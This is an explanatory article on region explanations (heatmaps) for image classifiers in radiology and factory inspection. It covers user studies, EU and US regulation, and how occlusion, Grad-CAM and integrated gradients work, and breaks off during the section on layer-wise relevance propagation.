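# Explainable AI in radiology and industrial fault detection: why clinicians and engineers ask which image regions drove a classifier

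## What a region explanation is and what it is for

Explainable AI is a family of methods for showing people what an AI system's output is based on. In radiology and factory inspection, where the input is an image, these methods usually produce a region explanation, which is a mark on the image meant to show which part led the model to its answer. The mark is most often a heatmap, or saliency map, a coloured overlay that gives each part of the image a relevance value. Red and yellow usually stand for high values and blue for low ones.

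A radiologist opens a chest X-ray labelled "lung lesion, 87%" and has to decide whether the patient needs a CT scan. In an electronics factory, an inspector looks at a photograph of a circuit board labelled "quality score 42" and has to decide whether to scrap the board. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues gave similar tasks to American radiologists and to workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland.

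An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a number for each category it was trained to recognize. The X-ray network in that study returns ten numbers, for labels such as lung lesion, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and support devices. It was trained on 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients. Someone then has to choose the cutoff at which a number counts as a "yes". The board score is calculated differently. According to the supplement to the study's 2024 preprint, software measures how closely the photograph resembles pictures of faultless boards, rescales the similarity to run from 0 to 100, and treats anything under 90 as suspect. So a score of 42 does not mean that the board has a 42% chance of working.

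The expert has little way to check either number. The radiologist knows what a nodule looks like, how a blood vessel seen end-on can imitate one, and perhaps what last year's X-ray showed, but the figure 87 has no position or shape to compare with any of that. Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, compare such a score to a pathology report that reads only "Malignant, confidence: 94%". They add that the probability expresses how strongly the model favours an answer, not how reliable the answer is, and that a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. Senoner and colleagues conclude that people who cannot assess a prediction cannot correct it, so their expertise is wasted. Studies often call such an aid black-box AI, but score-only AI is a plainer name, since the user gets a score and no region explanation.

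A red patch over the upper left lung gives the radiologist a particular spot to examine, and radiologists have trained for years to judge whether such a spot holds a lesion.

### Checking one image and auditing the model

People use region explanations to check individual outputs and to audit models. When checking an output, a clinician looks at the marked spot to see whether there is really a lesion there. When auditing a model, people look across many images to find out whether its outputs depend on the lungs or on something like the lettering in the corner of the film. They are looking for shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the available data but have nothing to do with the disease or defect.

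In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) link the two uses of an explanation to different people. A developer wants to know why a model errs in order to repair it, for instance by collecting more training data. A clinician wants to know whether to use or ignore a particular output. Müller's *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, draws a similar distinction between "AI-focused" tasks, such as detecting a model's biases, and "image-focused" tasks, such as classifying the picture correctly. Any benefit from the maps usually appeared only when the AI was wrong in AI-focused tasks, and only when it was right in image-focused tasks. This is a problem for using heatmaps as a safety check on single images, because such a check is meant to catch wrong outputs.

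The two jobs also call for different qualities in an explanation. Localisation is how well a marked region matches the place where an expert says the disease or defect is. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually used. Lago and colleagues give an example of a heatmap that is faithful but localises poorly. A flawed classifier separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information printed in the background, and the heatmap highlights that print. It misses the tumour, but it shows an auditor what the classifier used.

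Researchers disagree about whether a clinician checking one image also needs the explanation to be faithful to the model. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) treats faithfulness as a prerequisite, because users verify a decision by judging how plausible the explanation is, and that judgement concerns the model only if the explanation reflects the model. In *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) concede that saliency maps, like other explanations computed after the fact, only approximate a model's reasoning and may fail to expose spurious correlations, but they argue that the maps can still help users tell right outputs from wrong ones.

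Both positions are partly right, depending on what the expert infers from the map. An unfaithful map can still help a radiologist find a nodule if the nodule lies in the red area. But the radiologist cannot use that map to infer what drove the classifier's score. If the red patch lies on the shoulder, the classifier may have relied on the shoulder, or it may have relied on the nodule and the map is poor.

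Even a faithful map is an incomplete explanation. Hatherley and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's complaint that saliency maps explain nothing "except where the network is looking", and Müller likewise points out that the maps don't show what the model does with the information there. An inspector who sees a capacitor highlighted can't tell from the map whether the part is the wrong type or is mounted the wrong way round.

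### Three marks that look alike

At least three kinds of software draw coloured patches or outlines on an image. These marks look much the same on screen, but a wrong mark means something different for each kind of software.

The classifier in the X-ray study outputs a lesion score but no location. Its developers produced the heatmap with Grad-CAM, an attribution method, which is a procedure that divides a trained model's output among the parts of its input. Grad-CAM works backwards from the lesion score through the network to estimate which areas of the image raised it. The heatmap therefore describes the model, and it can be accurate even when the areas marked red contain no lesion.

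The circuit board images came with an anomaly map, a heatmap showing how far each part of an image departs from examples of normal products or scans. Bright pixels differ from the corresponding pixels on faultless boards, and blue pixels resemble them. Senoner and colleagues call this explainable AI too. The label is defensible because their quality score measures similarity to faultless boards, and the map makes a similar comparison across the image. But the map measures the product. It shows that an area looks unusual and does not explain why the difference should count as a defect. *LogicQA* (2025), which presents a system that answers questions about factory images, makes this criticism of anomaly maps in general. Dust or a change of lighting can also make a good board look unusual.

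The box drawn by a detector, a model trained to find lesions and report their positions, is the model's output. It gives a location, as "87%" gives a probability, and needs explaining just as much. The FDA's guidance to manufacturers describes computer-assisted detection devices as systems intended to "identify, mark, highlight" or otherwise direct attention to parts of an image that may reveal abnormalities. American regulation puts diagnostic software for lesions suspicious for cancer in a separate class, as the FDA (2020) pointed out when it reclassified image analysers. Lago and colleagues show the difference between a detector's output and an explanation of it. They took a detector trained to find breast lesions, ran it on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion, and then computed heatmaps to explain its output.

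Strictly, only a heatmap computed from a model's output is an explanation, and a map does not qualify just because it comes from inside the model. *Deciding Without Pointing* (Lee, 2026) tested Clef-flash, a model that answers a typed question about an image ("does this part have a defect?") with a probability for each option. Its final stage, a small module called the decision head, assigns attention weights to every part of the image, and these can be displayed as a heatmap. On MVTec AD, a standard collection of product photographs, the model detected defects well, with an average AUROC of 0.924 across product types. AUROC here is the chance that a defective image scores higher than a sound one. Lee then used the same measure to test whether the attention weights within each defective image were higher on defective pixels than on intact ones. The result was 0.391, below the 0.5 expected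 by chance.

Lee then blocked the head's attention to the image entirely. Detection stayed the same, and no verdict changed at the default threshold. The head's attention weights did not locate the defect or affect the decision. Attention in an earlier part of the model did fall on the defects, with a score of 0.863, but it shifted when Lee asked a different question about the same image. Lee cautions that this agreement with the defect outlines is not evidence that the decision used those positions.

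### What the expert is supposed to conclude

When the AI flags something in an image and marks a region, the expert compares that region with what they know of anatomy or circuit boards. If the region makes sense, they have more reason to accept the output, and if it doesn't, they have more reason to doubt it. The AI may be right or wrong and the region sensible or not, so there are four possible outcomes. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) named these outcomes in *Fool Me Once?*, a study of 85 doctors and medical students reading chest X-rays. Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, from 1 to 7, and the researchers split the ratings at the median.

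| | Marked region sensible | Marked region not sensible |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | Convincing: the expert confirms the finding at the marked spot and accepts | Confusing: the expert should read the whole image before rejecting anything |
| **AI wrong** | Misleading: the expert should find nothing at the marked spot and overrule | Revealing: the expert notices the odd region, looks again and overrules |

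In one of the study's misleading cases, the AI wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs) on an X-ray and showed explanations that the radiologists had rated highly. Participants who saw the explanations tended to accept the suggestion. In a confusing case, the AI correctly identified aspiration (material breathed into the lungs), but the poor explanations made participants less likely to agree. The factory equivalent of a confusing case is a misplaced highlight, which marks an intact area when the real fault is elsewhere in the image. The AI correctly classifies a board as defective, but the inspector examines the marked solder joint, finds it sound, and may approve the board.

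The scheme is limited as a guide to action because the expert can see whether the region is sensible (the column) but not whether the AI is right (the row). The rule "accept if the region is sensible, reject if not" gives the right answer for convincing and revealing cases and the wrong one for the other two. Whether the rule helps overall depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI is right on 90 images out of 100, that the region is sensible on 80 of those 90, and that it is visibly odd on 7 of the 10 errors. An expert who followed the rule mechanically would get 80 + 7 = 87 images right, three fewer than by agreeing with the AI every time. If the AI were right on only 70 images and the heatmaps were of the same quality, the rule would raise the total from 70 to about 83. The more accurate the AI, the larger the share of odd-looking regions that belong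 to correct outputs.

So when a highlighted region looks odd, it is better to read the image again from scratch than to reject the output. Aktas and colleagues advise radiologists to confirm the finding independently even when the heatmap is correctly placed. They also advise asking whether the highlighted area is a label, an artefact or a patient identifier, and whether the model's confidence fits the difficulty of the case.

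All of this applies only when the AI has flagged something. In the study by Kayser and colleagues, every case came with a suggested finding. When the software passes an image as clear, there is no suggested finding to check a mark against, so a region explanation does little to help catch a lesion that the AI has missed.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

Studies of these aids need to score both the AI and the person using it. The X-ray task, for example, had 50 images, 7 with at least one lung lesion and 43 without. The AI alone correctly classified 5 of the 7 images with lesions and 40 of the 43 without.

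Sensitivity is the share of diseased or defective cases that the reader or model catches, here 5/7 or 71.4%. Factory studies call it the defect detection rate. (Senoner and colleagues label the diseased and defective cases "negatives", against medical custom, so the "true negative rate" in their paper is sensitivity.) Specificity is the share of healthy or faultless cases correctly passed, 40/43 or 93.0%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

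balanced accuracy = ½ × (5/7 + 40/43) = 82.2%

Ordinary accuracy would be 45 out of 50, or 90%, which makes the AI look better than it is. A program that called every X-ray clear would score 86%, because 43 of the 50 are clear, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing. With these numbers, each missed lesion lowers balanced accuracy by 7.1 percentage points, and each false alarm lowers it by 1.2.

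Two more measures describe how a person handles the AI's advice. Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. The AI above missed two lesions and raised three false alarms, so it was wrong on 5 images. A radiologist using it might find both missed lesions, accept two of the false alarms, and suspect lesions on nine clear X-rays that the AI had correctly passed. This radiologist over-relied on 2 of the 5 wrong outputs (40%) and under-relied on 9 of the 45 right ones (20%). They caught all 7 lesions but correctly passed only 32 of the 43 clear images. Their balanced accuracy is therefore 87.2%, five points better than the AI alone, but their ordinary accuracy is 78%, twelve points worse. Whether the radiologist's results are preferable to the AI's depends on how the harm of a missed lesion compares with that of an unnecessary CT scan.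 Senoner and colleagues consider the missed lesion the more serious error, and they take the same view of an undetected defect in a circuit board.

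## Who asks for region explanations, and why

Radiologists who use detection software every day may complain more about false alarms than about missed lesions. Del Gaizo (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 doctors in an American practice that reads scans remotely. They had access to CINA, an FDA-cleared program from Avicenna.ai that looks for bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans. In the optional comments, 22 radiologists mentioned false alarms and 4 mentioned missed bleeds.

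Only 12 of the 65 radiologists agreed that false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. Seven said the tool shortened their reading time, and 22 said the time they spent on false alarms outweighed its benefits. Specialists in brain imaging were more likely to say the latter (12 of 23) than the other radiologists (10 of 42). Respondents blamed many of the false alarms on patient movement, streaks in the image, and calcium deposits in the falx, the membrane between the two halves of the brain. These deposits can be mistaken for bleeding because calcium and fresh blood both look bright on CT.

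A fairly accurate program can still produce mostly false alarms when the disease is rare. In an invented example, 40 of 1,000 head scans show a bleed, and a program catches 36 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 960. Radiologists then get 84 alerts, 48 of them false. Del Gaizo cites earlier researchers who call this the "accuracy paradox".

CINA already drew an overlay on the scan, but some of these radiologists asked for a more precise one, along with fewer false alarms, faster results and training. Del Gaizo doesn't report how many asked for better localisation, and none of the 15 rating questions dealt with the overlay. A radiologist can dismiss an alarm in seconds if the mark sits exactly on a calcified falx, but has to search the scan again if the mark covers half the brain.

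Thirty-three of the 65 respondents trusted the tool's output when it matched their own reading, but only two trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. A good region mark could help most when the two conflict, since a radiologist who saw nothing and then gets an alert has either missed a bleed or received a false alarm. Del Gaizo suggests that users may need clearer localisation or a statement of confidence before such alerts can usefully influence them. Twenty-one respondents also felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI, and one wrote that the tool "could potentially 'frame' me".

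These opinions about one product in one practice show what annoyed its users, but not whether a sharper overlay would have led to better readings.

### Ten radiologists compare three kinds of explanation

In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) asked directly about explanations. They recruited ten nuclear medicine radiologists, with an average of 14.7 years' experience, from eight British institutions to stage lung cancer. PET-CT combines an anatomical scan with a map of where the body takes up a radioactive sugar, which many tumours absorb strongly. TNM staging grades the main tumour (T), the spread to lymph nodes (N) and the spread to distant organs (M).

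Each radiologist staged three patients. For each patient, they first chose a stage alone, then could revise it after seeing an AI recommendation and again after seeing an explanation. The type of explanation changed from patient to patient. One was a heatmap on the scan. Another was a plot of the broader patterns, or "concepts", that the AI had supposedly learned from its training data. The third was a decision tree of the AI's staging rules.

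The study used mock-ups instead of a working AI. A consultant radiologist prepared the recommendations and explanations from real radiology reports, and the researchers altered one recommendation for each participant to provoke a disagreement. They chose mock-ups because a real explanation method might misdescribe its model, which would have made the three types of explanation hard to compare. As a result, the radiologists judged heatmaps without the technical faults that real ones can have.

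After each case, they rated how likely they were to adopt a system with that explanation, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 meant they were equally likely to adopt score-only AI. They also rated how useful the explanation was for deciding whether to accept or reject the recommendation.

| Explanation | Willingness to adopt (median) | More / equally / less willing than with score-only AI | Usefulness (median) |
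|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 5.0 | 10 / 0 / 0 | 3.5 |
| Concept plot | 4.5 | 9 / 1 / 0 | 4.0 |
| Decision tree | 4.0 | 8 / 1 / 1 | 4.0 |

All three types raised willingness to adopt. For the heatmap, the reported p-value of 0.001 matches the chance that all ten radiologists would lean towards it if each had been equally likely to lean either way, which is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The preference within this group is therefore unlikely to be luck. Other radiologists may not share it, because the researchers found participants through personal referrals and all ten also co-authored the paper.

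The heatmap came first for adoption but last for usefulness, and six radiologists ranked it their favourite. In interviews they praised it as easy to use and close to their routine of looking for lesions, but some found it too shallow for staging. The decision tree could show why the AI put a lymph node in one category and not another, but it required more reading. Participants wanted to choose the depth of explanation according to the difficulty of the case.

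There is little evidence here that explanations help the people who want them. Radiologists changed only one staging after seeing an explanation, and that explanation was a concept plot, not a heatmap. Baskerville and colleagues suggest that radiologists could often infer from the recommended stage which lesions the AI had counted. For instance, if the AI reports distant spread and the radiologist has seen none, the radiologist already knows what to look for.

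Leaving a stage unchanged wasn't a failure either when the AI's recommendation had been deliberately altered, because the radiologist was right to ignore it. The heatmaps changed some radiologists' confidence, but only when the radiologists disagreed with the AI. The study's statistical tests compare ratings, not the accuracy of the final stages, so they can't show whether the heatmaps helped. Later experiments have measured experts' decisions with and without region explanations.

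Faults in the AI can also distort ratings of its explanations. One concept plot showed that the supposed AI relied on a crude rule, the distance of a lesion from the main tumour. An auditor would want to know this, but participants often blamed such flaws on the explanation and rated it lower. ITEA's *EXPLAIN guidebook*, written for process industries such as mining and paper, warns of the same confusion among operators, who often don't distinguish the model from its explanation the way designers do.

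The demand extends beyond these ten people. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a 2025 review, covers 16 qualitative articles on various kinds of medical AI, and 14 of them stress that health professionals need explanations of outputs. Only four mention how the model itself works. The articles discuss explanations in general, so they offer little evidence on whether doctors prefer a mark on the image to, say, a list of risk factors.

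Holm, Ferrara and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in nuclear medicine*, argue that documented accuracy may be enough when users can verify an output themselves, although an explanation can still help when the output is uncertain or wrong. This seems right for a large, obvious bleed, which any radiologist can confirm by looking. It's less convincing for a faint one, because a radiologist has to find it before verifying it, and a marked region helps them find it.

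### What engineers and inspectors want

There is less evidence from factories, and much of it concerns AI that doesn't analyse images. Researchers publish many heatmaps of industrial defects, but this doesn't show that inspectors asked for them. According to *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), most papers with such heatmaps present them as illustrations, without testing whether the highlighted pixels drive the prediction.

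The clearest statement from engineers comes from *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0* (Mević and Krivić, 2026). Mević and Krivić interviewed four process engineers at the chipmaker Infineon, for about 15 minutes each, about software that predicts product properties such as film thickness from machine sensor readings. One engineer said, "I want it to tell me where to look for the error". Here "where" means a machine setting or a production step rather than a region of an image.

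The four engineers wanted different things depending on their jobs. The two who ran daily production wanted to know which inputs the software used, whether the values were within limits, and whether it had registered events such as maintenance or a change of recipe. The two who developed new processes wanted to know how confident a prediction was and what would happen if they changed a parameter. None of them asked for attribution scores, the standard output of explanation software for sensor data. They expected to build trust in the AI by running it alongside existing procedures and comparing results, sometimes over years. Because AI played almost no part in their daily work, they were describing what they would want from such a system rather than their experience of using one.

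In a second example from the chip industry, the main reason for seeking explanations was also to trace a fault to its cause. *Augmented intelligence* (Senoner and Feuerriegel, 2023) describes a project in which AI explained how production variables were related to quality problems. The plant's engineers used their own knowledge to design experiments based on these relations, confirmed the causes and cut quality losses by more than half. That reduction came from the whole project, including the experiments, so it doesn't measure the benefit of the explanations alone. Senoner heads EthonAI, a company that sells AI to manufacturers.

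The location of a defect in an image could be the first clue in this kind of search. If every tenth board is scratched in the same corner, an engineer has reason to look at whatever touches that corner. A heatmap can show where the scratch is, but someone who knows the production line still has to work out which machine is causing it.

The decision to scrap or keep a part is more immediate. *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* (Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues, 2025) draws on two years of workshops and interviews with manufacturers and technology suppliers. Oppermann and colleagues report that people open individual inspection results to compare the AI's label with their own judgement, then confirm or overrule it. Some do this as a spot check or to satisfy a regulation, others to improve the model or learn from it. The researchers propose heatmaps for viewing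 these results, particularly to highlight areas where the AI and the inspector disagree, but they had not yet tested the idea. They also warn of "explanation fatigue" if software keeps explaining what the user already knows.

Trade publications describe a similar division of labour. The American Welding Society's *AI and the Inspector's Eye* (2026) describes the inspector as weighing what an algorithm has flagged and making the decision. This explains why an inspector might want evidence about a suspected crack, but it is a trade body's view of the job, not a survey of what inspectors want.

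Inspectors also need to tell real defects from harmless oddities. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Machine Vision Maturity* identifies false alarms, which one supplier calls "pseudo-defects", as the failure that has most damaged the credibility of AI inspection. The OECD's *AI in manufacturing*, which reviews AI use in European industry, lists changing light, subtle defects and high rates of false alarms and misses among the obstacles reported in the literature. One can infer from these problems that a heatmap would help. An inspector who sees that the marked area is a speck of dust can wipe the board and pass it, much as a radiologist can dismiss an alert that marks a calcium deposit.

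People in other factory jobs have a related reason for wanting explanations, which is that they know things missing from the software's data. Heider, Albrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions*, questioned all 11 members of a production planning team at a multinational manufacturer and found strong demand for explanations of AI-generated schedules. The company's databases were incomplete, so a schedule could rest on a false assumption. A planner who could see which constraint had ruled out a job could quickly check whether that constraint was real. Heider and colleagues describe evidence from real industrial settings as scarce.

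Demand for explanations in factories is plausible and fairly well argued, but demand there for marked image regions is mostly an extrapolation. The evidence from medicine is better. It comes from 65 users of a working image tool and ten specialists who tried heatmaps, though neither group is a representative sample of radiologists.

### What regulators require

The EU's AI Act and the FDA's rules for medical devices call for information that allows people to use an AI system properly and, in the EU, to overrule it, but neither requires a heatmap or any other region explanation.

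The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many AI-enabled medical devices. Three of its articles are relevant to explanations.

Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's performance and limitations. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", so the article allows for systems that can't explain them.

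Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, stay alert to over-reliance, and disregard, override or reverse the output. It mentions interpretation tools but prescribes none. A heatmap, training or a well-tested measure of uncertainty might help a hospital meet this standard. A misleading heatmap could make compliance harder by encouraging over-reliance.

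Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them. The right belongs to the person affected and covers the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, so it would not entitle a radiologist to see which pixels raised a score. Aktas and colleagues point out in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* that Article 86 does not apply to medical devices, and that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does not create a universal right to a technical explanation of AI-assisted medical decisions.

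Mević and Krivić read the two laws more broadly, as establishing a right to explanation for consequential automated decisions. But for the AI Act they cite the European Commission's 2021 proposal, not the law that was passed. The narrower reading is the better guide for a chest X-ray. Scrapping a circuit board isn't a decision about a person.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Standalone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027. AI embedded in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

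Many factory inspection systems will probably never face either deadline. Under Article 6 of the Act as adopted in 2024, a system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's approval before sale. It can also be high-risk if it is used for a listed sensitive purpose, such as recruitment or managing workers. The list does not include checking solder joints for cosmetic or electrical faults, and software that stays in the factory is not ordinarily a component of the boards it inspects.

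Whether a system counts as high-risk can depend on its use. A camera system that stops a press when a hand comes too close may qualify through the product route, with the 2028 date, because it has a safety function. If a company used its inspection software to rate individual workers by the defects they let through, the list of sensitive purposes could apply, with the 2027 date. Manufacturers evidently find the boundaries unclear, since the OECD recommends practical guidance for each sector to address concerns about high-risk classification.

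In the United States, the FDA regulates imaging AI as a medical device. In June 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. The regulators recommend that manufacturers tell users about a device's intended use, performance, limitations and data, and, "where appropriate", about the model or the general approach behind it. The principles aren't binding, but Aktas and colleagues think they increasingly shape what the FDA expects from manufacturers.

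Under the US 21st Century Cures Act, some software that advises doctors is exempt from device regulation. One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, however well it explains its output, so adding a heatmap to a brain-bleed detector doesn't exempt it from FDA oversight.

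## How heatmaps are computed

Neither EU nor American law requires a heatmap, so developers decide whether to offer one and how to compute it. They can cover parts of the image and rerun the model, trace a score back to an inner layer of the network or all the way to the pixels, or compare each part of the image with stored examples of normal products.

### Occlusion

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier relies on a region of an image is to hide that region, a method called occlusion. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. The more the probability drops, the more the classifier depended on what the square covered.

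Suppose a classifier gives a chest X-ray a lesion score of 0.87, and a developer covers one quarter of the image at a time.

| Covered quarter | New score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Upper right | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Lower left | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Lower right | 0.90 | −0.03 |

The upper left quarter would be red on the heatmap. The lesion score rose slightly when the developer covered the lower right quarter, so something there had been lowering it. Smaller squares give a finer map but take longer. On a 224 × 224 pixel image, 16-pixel squares laid side by side need 14 × 14 = 196 extra runs of the model.

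Occlusion measures how the classifier's output changes when part of an image is covered. The region that affects the output most can differ from the one that most strongly activates features inside the network. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, the strongest feature in a late layer responded to lettering on a car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

The grey square can itself distort the heatmap. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that a score may fall after such a change simply because the training data contained nothing like the altered image. An X-ray with a grey block over the lung, for example, doesn't look like an X-ray of a healthy lung. Occlusion can also miss duplicated evidence. If an X-ray shows two lesions and either one is enough for a high score, covering them one at a time barely changes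 the score, so neither appears on the heatmap.

Two related methods, LIME and SHAP, deal with this by hiding regions in many combinations. Aktas and colleagues describe both in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*. LIME divides the image into irregular segments, hides different sets of them, and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. SHAP estimates how much each segment adds to the score, on average, when combined with different sets of the others. Some combinations hide both lesions, which lowers the score, so both are counted as contributing to it.

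### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM needs only one run of the model and a partial pass backwards through it. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues designed it for convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters over an image in a series of layers. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and corners, and later layers respond to more complex structures. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are complex but the grid still preserves their rough position.

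The software first works out how much the score y for the chosen category would change if each number in feature map Aₖ rose slightly. These rates of change are called gradients. Averaging them over the Z cells of the grid gives the feature map a single weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero, an operation called ReLU:

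heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

A tiny network might have two feature maps of four cells each. If the gradients for the first map are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, its weight is their average, 0.5. If the second map has a weight of −0.2, its pattern lowers the score.

| Cell | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.2 × map 2 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −0.4 | 0 |
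| Bottom left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |

The finished heatmap has 2 and 0 in its top row and 0.5 and 0 in its bottom row. The right-hand side looks irrelevant, although it counted against the category. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because they want to show what raises the score, and because the negative areas in their photographs were likely to belong to other objects. That makes sense for a picture of a cat and a dog, but less sense for a scan, where a radiologist would also like to know what counted against cancer. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest reversing the sign of the gradients to recover this evidence. In the example, this changes the top row to 0 and 0.4 and the bottom row to 0 and 0.6.

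Averaging the gradients is also a simplification, because it gives each feature map one weight for the whole image, even if the map's pattern raises the score in one place and lowers it in another. When Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 photographs, the two methods agreed only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.254. A correlation of 1 would mean that both methods ranked the regions in the same order, and 0 that their orders were unrelated. The three older methods they tested agreed with occlusion even less, with correlations between 0.168 and 0.220.

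### Why the red patch is so large

Convolutional networks usually reduce an image's resolution as they process it. By the last convolutional layer, a common network such as ResNet-50 has reduced a 224 by 224 pixel image to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each corresponding to a square 32 pixels wide. A heatmap computed at this layer has one value per cell. The software stretches these 49 values over the image's 50,176 pixels and blends neighbouring values, which produces a smooth blob and hides the grid.

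If the X-ray covers 35 cm of the patient, each cell is 5 cm wide. A lung nodule is by definition no more than 3 cm across, so a single red cell could contain a nodule, parts of two ribs and several blood vessels. On a photograph showing 10 cm of a metal part, a cell is about 14 mm wide, while a hairline crack may be 0.1 mm wide.

The crack may have disappeared even earlier, when the software shrank that photograph to 224 pixels and each pixel came to cover about 0.45 mm. A heatmap cannot restore detail lost before the image reached the model. Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023) acknowledge the same problem with their X-rays in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*. They trained models to recognise pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and warn that shrinking the images to 224 pixels may have made subtle cases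 undetectable.

CT and MRI scans add a third dimension. Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* that when a 3D network shrinks the scan data internally, the resulting heatmap can be too coarse to show small lesions, even if the model received the complete scan. Most of the studies they reviewed displayed heatmaps as flat slices, which makes it harder to judge how far a marked region extends.

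Developers can get a finer grid by applying Grad-CAM to an earlier layer, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that it then distinguished categories less well. *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs* (2026) describes two variants intended to give more precise maps. Grad-CAM++ refines the weights, and Layer-CAM combines several layers. A sharper map may still highlight the wrong region, so researchers test localisation separately.

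### Tracing the score back to the pixels

Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation divide the model's output among individual pixels, so that the pixels' contributions add up to a known total.

The simplest way to score a pixel is by its gradient, which is how much the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. This fails when the output has levelled off and more evidence no longer raises it. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x appears irrelevant, although the output would be 0 if x were 0.

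Integrated gradients solves this by starting from a baseline, an image meant to contain no information, such as a completely black one. The software brightens the baseline step by step until it becomes the real image, and collects the gradients along the way. For pixel i, with real value xᵢ and baseline value x′ᵢ, the contribution to the output F is:

contribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

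In the example, the gradient is 1 as the input rises from 0 to 1 and 0 as it rises from 1 to 2. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. For any number of pixels, the contributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). If an X-ray scores 0.87 and a black image scores 0.02, the contributions must add up to 0.85. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually give a good approximation, and they recommend checking the sum and adding steps if it is not close to F(x) − F(x′).

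"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The highlighted pixels fell on what seemed to be lesions. The edges of the lesions had positive values and the interiors had negative ones, which suggested that the network relied on the boundaries. Grad-CAM could not have shown this difference because each cell in its heatmap is 32 pixels wide.

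The choice of baseline affects the result. A pixel that has the same value in the image and the baseline gets no credit, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows that with a black baseline, the method won't highlight the black parts of a killer whale. This could matter for pneumothorax, since air looks dark on an X-ray, and for dark cracks or holes in a product. Alternatives include a blurred copy of the image, which tends to favour fine detail, and an average over several random baselines. Researchers have also changed the path from baseline to image, as in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025).

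Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, needs no journey from a baseline. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output score and pass it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its share, called relevance, among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and its connection to neuron k has weight wᵢₖ, then:

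relevance passed from k to i = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

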